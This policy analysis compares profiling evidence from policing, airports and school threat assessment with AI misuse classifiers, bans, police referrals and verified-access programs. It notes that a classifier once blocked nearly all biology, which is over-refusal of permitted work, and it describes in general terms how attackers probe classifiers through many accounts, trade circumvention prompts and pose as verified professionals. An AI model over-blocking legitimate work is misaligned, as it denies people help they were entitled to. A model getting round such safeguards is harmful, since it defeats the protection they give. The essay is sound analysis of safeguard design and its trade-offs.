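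Martonosi and Barnett add that testing the system can discourage an attack. In their example, the system flags a lone attacker with 60 percent probability. He has a 15 percent chance of success if flagged and an 80 percent chance if not. He will attack only if his chance is at least 25 percent. If he never tests the system, he attacks with a 41 percent chance of success. If he tests it, he gives up when it flags him, so the chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent.

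That result assumes he acts alone. With the same numbers, if the system rates two members of a group independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes, so the group has a 51 percent chance of success. Martonosi and Barnett question the assumption of independence, since intelligence services may connect the members of a group and flag all of them.

Both papers favour better basic screening, which an attacker can't avoid by sending someone else. If the lone attacker makes no test flights, raising the profile's chance of flagging him from 60 to 70 percent would cut his chance of success from 41 to 34.5 percent. Making both levels of search ten percentage points better at finding weapons would instead cut it from 41 to 31 percent.

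### Press's square-root rule

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that, under certain conditions, checking people in proportion to their risk is no better than ignoring the risk, even when officials know how risky each person is. Under this strategy, someone nine times as likely to be an offender gets nine times as many checks.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, exactly one is an offender. Officials rate 100 of them as high-risk, and each of these is nine times as likely to be the offender as each of the other 900. The offender is then equally likely to be in either group, because 100 × 9 = 900 × 1. Officials check one person at a time and keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may check the same person repeatedly, as different airports might search the same traveller. If they check the offender, they always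 identify them.

Let x be the share of checks that go to the high-risk group. Each person in that group has a probability of x/100 of being chosen for any one check, so if the offender is among them, finding him takes 100/x checks on average. If he is in the other group, it takes 900/(1 − x). Since each case has a probability of one half, the overall average is:

average number of checks = 50/x + 450/(1 − x)

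This is lowest where moving a few checks from one group to the other no longer helps, which happens when 50/x² = 450/(1 − x)². Taking square roots gives (1 − x)/x = 3, so x is one quarter. Each high-risk person then gets three times as many checks as each low-risk person, which is the square root of the ninefold difference in their risk. The same reasoning works for any number of people, so the best probability of checking someone is proportional to the square root of their risk.

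The last column of the table shows what would happen if the ratings were worthless and everyone were equally likely to be the offender.

| Method | Share of checks on the high-risk group | Average checks needed if the ratings are right | Average checks needed if they are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Square root of risk | 25% | 800 | 1,120 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 1,000 | 1,640 |

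Proportional checking wastes effort by searching the same innocent high-risk people repeatedly. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* instead attributed the result to terrorists being vastly outnumbered, and took it to mean that ethnic profiling is no more effective than random checks. But if officials could remember whom they had cleared, they could work down the list from the highest risk and would find the offender after about 300 checks on average.

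Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, confirmed the square-root rule for checks without memory, though they called the mathematical formulation of Press's models sloppy. Their version also assumes that the risk estimates contain no error and that a check never identifies an innocent person as an offender.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, raised the more basic objection that Press minimized the average time until a check finds the offender, whereas an airport has to stop an armed attacker on the first attempt. The best plan is then to check the riskiest people first until the resources run out. In Meng's example, an airport can check 220 of 880 people. The attacker escapes 75 percent of the time if the airport chooses at random, 34 percent under the square-root rule and 15 percent if it checks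 the riskiest people first.

Meng is right about a single attempt, provided the estimates are good and the attacker can't influence them. Chakrabarti and Strauss challenge the second condition. If a rule never checks low-risk people, a group also knows exactly whom to send. Press's rule keeps everyone liable to a check, which gives some protection against this, although Press derived the rule for a different reason.

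### Formulas against expert judgment

Psychologists have compared statistical formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s, and the formulas usually do at least as well, so none of this shows that officials should trust their instincts instead. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnoses to reoffending. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only eight studies. A formula at least treats identical cases alike, while people weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, as the airport officers' referral rates suggest.

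*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that police officers frisked more than 40 percent of the people with the lowest estimated risk of carrying a weapon. They could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks if they had frisked only people with a high estimated risk. In a related 2016 study of stops in New York, Goel and colleagues found that the 6 percent of stops with the highest estimated risk would have produced most of the weapons.

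This is strong evidence that a statistical profile can work, but the police had records of a great many weapon stops, and each frisk showed at once whether the suspicion was right. Terrorism profiling has neither advantage. Even the police data are limited, because they cover only people whom officers had already chosen to stop.

In 2012, Fazel and colleagues combined studies of violence prediction tools covering about 25,000 people, mostly prisoners and psychiatric patients, of whom about 24 percent went on to offend. Typically, 41 percent of those rated medium or high risk later committed a violent offence, compared with 9 percent of those rated low risk. A 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues of sentencing tools used by courts found AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in the larger studies, which is poor to moderate.

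As with misuse classifiers, precision falls when offenders are rarer. A tool might flag 70 percent of future offenders and 30 percent of other people. If 24 percent of people offend, 42 percent of its flags are correct, which is close to the precision Fazel and colleagues found. If only 4 percent offend, the tool's precision drops to 9 percent.

The base rate for convicted terrorists is close to the lower one. Renard followed up 557 people convicted of terrorism offences in Belgium and reported in 2020 that fewer than 5 percent had returned to terrorism. Prisons and police use specialized guides for such cases, including the British ERG22+ and the American TRAP-18. There is much less evidence that these guides predict future attacks than there is for general violence tools, because so few people reoffend that studies following them forward find almost no cases. Researchers have mostly had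 to apply the guides to people whose history they already knew.

### School attackers and threat assessment

Studies of school shootings led investigators to rely less on profiles and more on specific conduct. The US Secret Service and the Department of Education examined 37 attacks by 41 current or former students between 1974 and 2000, and reported in 2002 that there was no accurate or useful profile of an attacker. Some attackers were isolated, others were popular, many had good grades, and nearly two-thirds had rarely or never been in trouble at school. The FBI, drawing on 18 cases, warned in a 2000 report that checklists of traits would wrongly label many harmless students.

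Even a trait that most attackers shared would have been little use for identifying them. About 71 percent of attackers had felt bullied or persecuted, but in surveys about a fifth of American students report being bullied. If 10 of 10 million students were planning an attack, a screen based on bullying would flag about seven of them along with two million others.

The investigators found more promising warning signs in the attackers' earlier behavior. In 81 percent of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. The Secret Service therefore recommended threat assessment, in which a team looks into a particular person after a worrying statement or act. The team asks whether he has a plan, whether he has tried to get a weapon and what is driving him. It can offer help as well as call the police.

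The 81 percent figure also comes only from attackers, so like the figures for traits, it lacks a comparison group. If one in 1,000 harmless students said something that sounded like a plan, teams screening the same 10 million students would receive reports on eight attackers and 10,000 others. Only about one report in 1,250 would concern a real attacker, which is still about 200 times the rate for the bullying screen. That is enough to justify a conversation and some checking, but far too low to justify an expulsion.

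A stated plan is also more useful than a trait because someone can check it. If a student has named a date and tried to buy a gun, the case that he is planning an attack becomes much stronger, while learning more about how a student was bullied doesn't reveal whether he plans to shoot anyone. An attacker can avoid talking about his plan more easily than he can avoid preparing for it.

In 2004, Cornell and colleagues reported on 188 threats from a test of the approach in 35 Virginia schools. The school teams quickly settled about 70 percent of the threats as jokes or outbursts of anger. Almost all the students were able to return to school, which suggests that the method is gentler than automatic expulsion. The results are weak evidence that the teams prevented violence, since students carry out very few threats anyway.

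Threat assessment can also revert to matching people to a type. In July 2024, a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Teachers and others had referred him three times to Prevent, the British program for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, the first time after he looked up school shootings on a school computer. An official review published in February 2025 concluded that officials had closed his case too early and given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology.

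The review makes a good case that officials should have looked harder at what he had done, but it can't show how many other people with similar files went on to harm nobody. Prevent received 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, and a rule that kept his case open would have kept many of those cases open too.

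## How far the policing and profiling evidence applies to AI classifiers

The policing evidence applies to AI classifiers only by analogy. Auditors found that many gang database entries were unsupported, and agencies could rarely show that their databases or airport profiles worked. Both methods rely on proxies to detect something rare, their users seldom learn whether a flag was correct, and the people they are meant to catch adapt. Misuse classifiers share these four features, so they will probably have the same problems.

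The argument assumes that the four features caused the problems, but some problems had other causes. CalGang contained babies because someone had mistyped their birth dates, an error that a developer with better records could avoid. The argument also assumes that AI systems share the features to a similar degree, which depends partly on what a company does after its classifier flags something.

### Judging a request and judging a person

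Police profiling and AI misuse classifiers both use proxies. Police may treat a tattoo as evidence of gang membership, and a classifier may treat the name of a toxin as evidence of a plan to poison someone. But a request is often much closer to the harm than a tattoo is. Only one of CalGang's ten criteria referred to a crime, whereas a person who asks for working ransomware is asking for the harmful thing itself. Refusing keeps it from them whatever they meant to do with it, so blocking a request can be justified even if the classifier misjudges the person's intent.

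This advantage shrinks for dual-use requests. A request whose answer could save a patient isn't harmful in itself, so the classifier has to infer the user's purpose from the topic. When Fable 5 launched, it blocked nearly all of biology, which affected students and virologists alike, much as the criterion "seen in gang areas" can apply to everyone who lives in one.

Anthropic runs one check that hardly relies on proxies. It compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Possessing such an image is generally a crime, so a match is strong evidence of one in a way that the wording of a question about a toxin never is.

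### Rare targets and unknown answers

For a classifier with a given sensitivity and specificity, the rarer the target behavior, the larger the share of flags that are false positives. This follows from Bayes' theorem, so it applies to prompts as well as passengers. The size of the effect depends on the base rate, so it can't be carried over from one setting to the other. About 24 percent of the people in Fazel's studies of violence prediction went on to offend, while nobody has reliably measured the base rate of AI misuse.

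Developers can check a classifier's accuracy more easily than police or airport screeners can check their own judgments, because developers can write requests with known labels and measure false positives and false negatives before release. The Transportation Security Administration spent more than a decade on behavior detection without producing comparable evidence.

But such labels don't cover the user's intentions. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the scientists in its five biological cases meant harm, even after investigating them. A company might know that its classifier catches 95 percent of requests for weapon instructions and still not know how many of the people it banned were planning to build a weapon.

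### Faster repairs and cheaper probing

Developers can also correct mistakes faster than the police did. Fable 5 returned with a retrained cybersecurity classifier 19 days after the export controls began, and Anthropic replaced the biology classifier about two months after launch. Chicago's police were still using their old gang data two years after inspectors criticized it. But quick corrections can add errors, as the June retraining did when it increased false positives on ordinary programming.

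Attackers can also test an AI system faster than an airport profile. To learn whom the profile doesn't flag, someone has to buy a ticket, travel, and let officers see their face. Tests of an AI system can be automated, as the lab that tried to copy Claude's reasoning could do with its 12,000 requests, and an attacker can run them from home through many accounts. The argument Chakrabarti and Strauss made about airports is therefore stronger for AI, but their figures don't transfer because they depended on how many passengers an airport could search.

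Probing a classifier leaves a record, which an unarmed test flight mostly doesn't. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity, and a company can search old conversations once it learns of a new technique. These measures help against someone who sends thousands of requests from one account, but much less against someone who buys a working method from the person who found it.

### Small costs and large harms

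Wrongly blocking a request usually does little harm, because the user gets an answer from a weaker model within seconds or rewords the question. A gang label, by contrast, could be used against someone in immigration court. AI misuse may also do far more harm than gang crime, since a classifier for biological weapons is meant to prevent deaths on a scale that no street gang could cause. Under the cost rule for acting on a flag, both differences justify blocking a request on much weaker evidence than police should need to label someone a gang member.

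The poor record of gang databases is therefore a weak argument against automatic blocking. But when a classifier blocks a whole topic, a toxicologist who works on it can't get past the block within minutes by rewording the request. And the possibility of an engineered pandemic doesn't justify a classifier that interrupts someone looking up a known software flaw.

### When flags accumulate on an account

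AI classifiers most resemble policing when a company adds up the flags on an account and uses the total to ban or report someone. The company is then judging a person, the consequences are harder to undo, and it will rarely learn whether it was right.

Suppose a company reviews every account with at least three flags in 100 exchanges. The classifier flags 5 percent of toxicologists' exchanges and 0.05 percent of other harmless users'. If flags occur independently within each group, a toxicologist has an 88 percent chance of reaching three, while another harmless user has a chance of about 1 in 51,000. Among a million harmless users, 1,000 of them toxicologists, the company would review about 880 toxicologists and 20 other people, so about 98 percent of the harmless people reviewed would come from a group that makes up 0.1 percent of harmless users.

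Here, three flags provide little more evidence than one, because they mostly reflect the same fact, the user's job. Boston's points for field contacts had the same defect, because a teenager could collect them repeatedly for having the same friends. The rule also misses a poisoner who asks only one question.

Combining evidence across an account can still find misuse that no single exchange reveals, such as the fake dating profiles in Anthropic's threat report. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as another example. Later evidence helps only if it adds something new. After nine questions about toxins, a tenth adds little, but a question about a named person's medicines adds a great deal.

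### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide on bans and referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a flag can lead to a police referral. Automated tools, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case or pass it on for closer review. If they find a violation serious enough for a ban, OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately and may ban the person's other accounts. Users can appeal.

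A smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company said it did not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy. When governments ask for user data, a separate policy allows OpenAI to hand it over only under valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025).

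Anthropic's sanctions range from warnings to account closure. Its description of them doesn't mention the police, but the company later committed to telling the US government about significant patterns of misuse.

OpenAI's procedure resembles school threat assessment more than a gang database, because reviewers look for signs that a particular person may act. But a school team can talk to the student, call the parents and find out whether he has tried to get a gun, while a company has only what the user typed. The company often can't check a threat without involving someone else, so a referral is closer to a request for an investigation than to a finding of guilt, though in practice that depends on how the police treat it.

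### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six people, including five students aged 12 or 13, died at the secondary school and two died at a home, according to *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026) by the RCMP, Canada's national police. The RCMP found the shooter dead at the school, where she had apparently killed herself. The B.C. government (2026) reported 27 wounded.

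OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and staff had reviewed it but had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The shooter also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, despite having a system for catching banned users who return.

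The automated screen therefore worked, at least on the first account. If there was a mistake, it was in what people decided to do about a correct flag. The ban didn't stop the shooter from using ChatGPT. She moved to another account, which OpenAI didn't connect with the first.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under its newer criteria, which can cover a user who may be dangerous but never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. The change should catch more people like the shooter. It will probably also produce more false reports, because referrals no longer depend on some of the details that make a threat easiest to check.

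*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were at the school filed 30 lawsuits in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. The remarks Bond quotes don't address whether the investigators recommended a report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

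Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because they haven't seen the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents in September, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

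### What a report might have prevented, and what it costs

British Columbia is suing OpenAI, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). That is possible but far from certain. Police had visited the shooter's home several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act, according to CTV News' *Lawyer weighs in on Tumbler Ridge gun seizures*. About two years earlier, they had seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner.

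This history supports both sides. Officers who already knew her might have taken a report about gun violence very seriously. But their earlier interventions had not prevented the attack, and they had never seized the main gun used at the school and did not know where it came from.

The uncertainty affects how strong the evidence for a report needs to be. In the cost rule for acting on a flag, the loss that a report would prevent is r × D, where D is the damage an attack would do and r is the chance that a report leads police to prevent it. If C is the cost of reporting a harmless person and p is the probability that the user will attack, a report is worthwhile when:

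p > C / (C + r × D)

If a false report does 100,000 units of harm and an attack does 100 million (both figures are invented), reporting someone is justified when the probability that they will attack is at least 0.1 percent, assuming police would always prevent the attack. If police would succeed only one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 1 percent. At that threshold, a company could be right to report 100 people even though 99 of them would never have hurt anyone.

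Those 99 false reports have to be weighed against missed cases like Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has said that it avoids over-enforcement partly because a visit from the police can be distressing (*Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*). Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that low reporting standards could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and would encourage companies to watch private writing more closely. The harm from each false report depends heavily on whether police respond with a phone call or with armed officers, and also on whether they keep the report. In Boston, a listing by another agency was worth nine of the ten points needed for inclusion in the gang database, and police could likewise give a company's report more weight than it deserves.

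In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to revisit every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider referring it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Suppose that produced 1,000 referrals, one of them about a future attacker. With the invented costs, the referrals would only just break even if police always prevented the attack, and would do more harm than good if police succeeded one time in ten.

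Nobody can tell from Tumbler Ridge how often the owners of such accounts go on to attack people. The public learned about this account because an attack followed, and doesn't know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned whose owners harmed nobody. The review of the Southport murders had the same limitation. OpenAI said it would now refer the account, but it made that judgment knowing what happened next. A better test would be to mix the June file with a few hundred similar ones and give them to reviewers who don't know which user became a killer.

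Geist argues that the company should answer for its processes and whether it followed them. That is a fair standard for blame, but the gang database audits checked the same thing, and an agency can fully comply with a bad rule. In June 2025 the attack was still eight months away, so a rule requiring imminent danger might have excluded the case even if the reviewers had judged the shooter correctly.

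### Public rules for reporting

AI companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence that users disclose to a chatbot, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026). The B.C. government (2026) wants Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds. Geist would first require companies to publish their standards and yearly totals of their disclosures to police.

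A Canadian bill would do some of this. The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), introduced in June as Bill C-34, covers chatbots and would require measures to intervene in a crisis. Operators would have to describe any protocol for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they alert them, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains that a new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police. The bill had not become law by October, when the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) listed freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights it could affect.

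A yearly count of police reports would be useful, but like a flag rate, it doesn't show how many of the reports were correct. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a count of 126,597 child safety reports to an American clearing house in the first half of 2026. To judge precision, the public would also need to know what police found when they followed up.

### Lessons and numbers

The policing evidence is a good reason to record the grounds for every ban and referral. California's auditors could identify 131 unsupported criteria because they had files to compare them with. An AI company can do this more easily because it can keep the messages themselves, the rule it applied and the reviewer's reasons. Someone outside the company also has to be able to examine these records, but in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI is challenging even a regulator's order for documents.

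Companies should also measure false positives and missed threats at each stage. A low false positive rate for the classifier doesn't show how often bans are wrong, and a classifier that catches every threat is little help if reviewers dismiss the real ones. Checking a random sample of bans and a sample of dismissed cases would help measure these errors, though imperfectly, because the people checking will often have to judge intent from the same text.

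Correcting mistakes matters more when the response is harsher, because a company can't undo a police visit the way it can restore an account. It should at least tell the police when it discovers that a report was mistaken. About a third of the objections to listings of minors in California succeeded, even though some of the families had not learned which criteria their children had met. Giving banned users specific reasons would make mistaken bans easier to contest, but it would also help attackers, who can test what they learn much more easily than a gang member can.

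Estimating how often an AI company wrongly blocks, bans or reports someone takes data on the company's own decisions, including what happened to the people it reported and to those it decided not to report. The policing figures can't provide that estimate. The finding that 23 percent of CalGang criteria lacked support concerns paperwork at four agencies, and the 0.6 percent arrest rate at airports depends on whom officers stopped and what police arrested them for.

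## Verified access, account history and human review

A company needs information from outside the text to tell a pharmacist from a poisoner who types the same question. It can check who users are before they ask, compare a request with others from the same account, or have a person investigate a flagged case.

### Anthropic's program for security professionals

Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity classifiers for security professionals who verify their identity. The *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, which replaced a single tier in October 2026.

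| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None set |

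Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. The program page doesn't give the number of applicants admitted or refused.

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs outside proof of its standing, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a recent flaw. A small firm with no such proof can submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

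Anyone can claim in a prompt to be a penetration tester, but to pass these checks, an impostor would have to forge or take over records that other people keep. Anthropic still takes some of the most important facts on trust. For example, a company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't describe checking individual approvals.

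Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. The biology safeguards also stay on. Anthropic warns that approved users will still sometimes be blocked by mistake.

### Programs for biologists, and OpenAI's versions

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professional researchers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it published *Expanding support for scientists*. Life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A separate subscription plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories offers cheaper usage but keeps the biology restrictions.

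OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence. Individuals can verify their own identity, while businesses request access for a team. Organizations applying through the enterprise form describe what they plan to do with the models, and their answers become part of the contract. The higher tiers include GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for security work.

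OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organizations. Applicants must prove their identity and show that the research fits the institution's mission. False information on the form is a breach of contract. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for select institutions that already have service agreements, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

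### What vetting does to the two kinds of error

Vetting lowers the base rate of misuse among the people it admits. If g is the share of legitimate users who get in and a is the share of attackers who do, then:

odds of misuse after vetting = odds before × a / g

Suppose 10,000 people want help with penetration testing and 100 of them are attackers. Vetting admits 80 percent of the legitimate users and 2 percent of the attackers, so 7,920 legitimate users and 2 attackers get access. The odds that a user is an attacker fall from 1 in 99 to 1 in 3,960, a factor of 40. If the costs stay the same, then under the cost rule for acting on a flag, a verified user's request has to look about 40 times as suspicious before a block is worthwhile.

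The harm from each kind of error may be different for verified users. A wrong block harms a professional more than a hobbyist, which favours an even looser threshold. But an attacker who can pass the checks is probably more capable than average, and that is a reason for a stricter one.

To see the effect on errors, suppose each person sends one request. The public classifier blocks 90 percent of the legitimate requests and 95 percent of the attackers' requests. A looser classifier for verified users blocks 5 percent of the legitimate requests and 40 percent of the attackers' requests.

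| | No program | Vetting admits 2% of attackers | Vetting admits 20% of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests blocked | 8,910 | 2,178 | 2,178 |
| Attackers' requests let through | 5 | 6 | 16 |

With good vetting, false positives fall by three-quarters and the company misses about one more attacker. If the vetting is poor, false positives fall just as much, but the number of missed attackers triples.

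Fair evidence supports the benefit of verified access, since Mythos 5.1 outscored Fable 5.1, its more restricted counterpart, on a programming test. It is unknown how often impostors gain access, because a successful one looks like any other approved user. A company could measure this by paying people to apply under false identities, much as it already pays people to attack its classifiers.

Verification may also make evasion attempts better evidence of malicious intent. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) predicted that the first document most security teams would share would be a list of prompts for getting around Fable 5's fallbacks. If honest testers use such prompts, an attempt to trick the classifier is weak evidence of malicious intent. Once those testers can get the same help legitimately, people who keep trying to trick the classifier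 are more likely to be attackers.

### Account history and the 30-day rule

A request that looks harmless on its own may look suspicious alongside others from the same account. Suppose someone uploads a contract authorizing tests on one company's network, then asks for help scanning addresses that belong to another company. Neither message has to contain a suspicious word, but together they suggest that the scan goes beyond what the contract authorizes.

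Account history can also help clear people of suspicion. Months of routine dosing questions make it more believable that a question about a toxin comes from a pharmacist. An attacker could buy an old account or pretend to have a job for months, but having to do either would make evasion harder.

A company can't make these comparisons if it deletes each exchange immediately, as many business customers' contracts required. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Forrester, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and customers could not opt out. Anthropic said it wanted the data to catch new attacks, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false positives. It promised to log all human access to the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

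Deleting records after 30 days makes it harder to detect an attacker who works slowly. If someone spreads a project over ten weekly requests, the company never holds more than five of them at once, unless it already had a reason to keep them longer. If the company learns of a new jailbreak 45 days after someone used it, the record of that use is probably gone. Keeping data longer would help catch more misuse, but nearly all the stored data would belong to harmless people, and some of it would contain medical or legal secrets that a breach could expose.

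Anthropic has since softened the rule for businesses. In September, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. The data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, Anthropic runs automated monitoring on it, and the customer does any human review by default.

This arrangement suits a bank whose employee misuses its account, because the bank has good reason to investigate. It is much weaker when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, as with the platform that sent refused virus questions to other companies' models. The automated checks would still run, but the reviewers would work for the suspected customer. Anthropic calls the system state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use, but its announcement gives no detection rate.

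Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form for the verification program, excluded organizations with zero retention. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* suggested that such customers open a separate workspace with retention turned on. Until the new system is ready, however, eligible verified customers who already have zero retention can keep it, even for Mythos 5.2. As a result, some of the customers with the loosest cybersecurity safeguards leave no history for Anthropic to search. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI has warned that access to its more permissive security models may come with limits where it can't see how customers use them.

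The evidence for account monitoring comes mostly from recorded cases, such as the fake dating profiles. Those cases don't show how many harmless accounts a company would also flag.

### What a human reviewer can add

A reviewer who sees only the flagged message may catch obvious false positives, such as a question about killing a Python process, by reading carefully. But when a pharmacist and a poisoner could send the same message, the reviewer still can't tell from the message which of them sent it.

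New facts about a user can greatly change the probability that a flagged request is harmful. In the earlier example of two checks misled by the same wording, a request flagged by both had a 3.3 percent chance of being harmful. Suppose a reviewer calls the hospital where the user claims to work, and it has no record of them. If that answer is 20 times as likely for a poisoner as for a harmless user, the probability rises to 41 percent. If the hospital instead confirms the job, and that answer is 20 times as likely for a harmless user, the probability falls to about 0.2 percent. AI companies will rarely make such a call over a single flag, but a verification program makes a similar check once, in advance.

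Knowing who wrote a transcript can make human review much easier. When Anthropic searched its human feedback platforms, about 95 percent of the flagged transcripts came from its own teams or from safeguard testers. These writers were presumably easier to identify than strangers would be, so staff had few transcripts left to read.

### Appeals and second applications

A user who appeals can supply facts that neither the classifier nor the reviewer had. When a single request on Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again, sending feedback, or applying for verification if the work is defensive security. Feedback may help the company narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't unblock the request.

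Account sanctions are more serious than blocks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, but the company can limit, suspend or close an account if it suspects one. OpenAI lets banned users appeal.

Appeal statistics don't measure how often a company bans accounts by mistake. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts, 5,000 owners appeal, and 150 get their accounts back. Three percent of the appeals succeeded, and the company reversed 0.15 percent of its bans. But many wrongly banned people may open another account instead of appealing, and reviewers may uphold some mistaken bans. Anthropic's transparency reports combine bans, appeals and reversals for all kinds of violation, so they can't show how often appeals from biologists or penetration testers were justified.

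Anthropic lets applicants rejected from its cybersecurity program reapply after seven days, which also gives impostors more chances to get in. If each decision takes two days, someone could apply for Defense Access about 40 times a year. If each application had an independent 2 percent chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in a year would be 55 percent. The real chance should be lower, because Anthropic can compare each application with the previous one, and resubmitting a forged passport doesn't make it more convincing.

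### People who can't prove who they are

Verification favours people with a recognized position. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester without a registered firm can't get access to exploit writing, however skilled they are. OpenAI's biology program permits scientific education under an institution's supervision, which may help a student at an approved university but not someone studying alone.

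The checks also reduce users' privacy. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic can store a scan of the ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face, depending on the method. Some security researchers work under pseudonyms and may not want to apply.

Location can also count against an applicant. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organization's legal environment among the reasons for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations. The risk that a government could seize an account is real, but an honest researcher can't do anything about it, so the researcher's country works much like the "seen in gang areas" criterion in CalGang.

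*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that offering a tool through an API with appropriate oversight can broaden access while keeping its use responsible. This is a good argument if the tool would otherwise be kept private. People who fail verification can still use the public models. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits to security work, some of it for teams that protect open-source software.

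But a verification program can leave unverified users worse off. In the example with 10,000 users, 1,980 legitimate users and 98 attackers remain unverified. Attackers make up 4.7 percent of this group, up from 1 percent of all users. A company that followed the cost rule would then have a reason to block unverified users more readily, even though their behavior had not changed. Universities or professional bodies could reduce the problem by vouching for people who have no employer to do it.

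### Stolen accounts and trusted insiders

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so Anthropic requires organizations to attest to security controls, which are stricter for higher tiers. Defense Access customers must replace API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, they can't use long-lived keys and must have a second login step that resists phishing. Red Team customers also need background checks and devices that the organization controls. These precautions are sensible, although Anthropic relies on the customer's word for some of them.

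If a verified firm builds a product that lets its customers prompt the model, those customers get the looser safeguards without being verified themselves. Anthropic doesn't yet allow such products, but it accepts applications from firms whose own staff use the model and give clients only the finished work.

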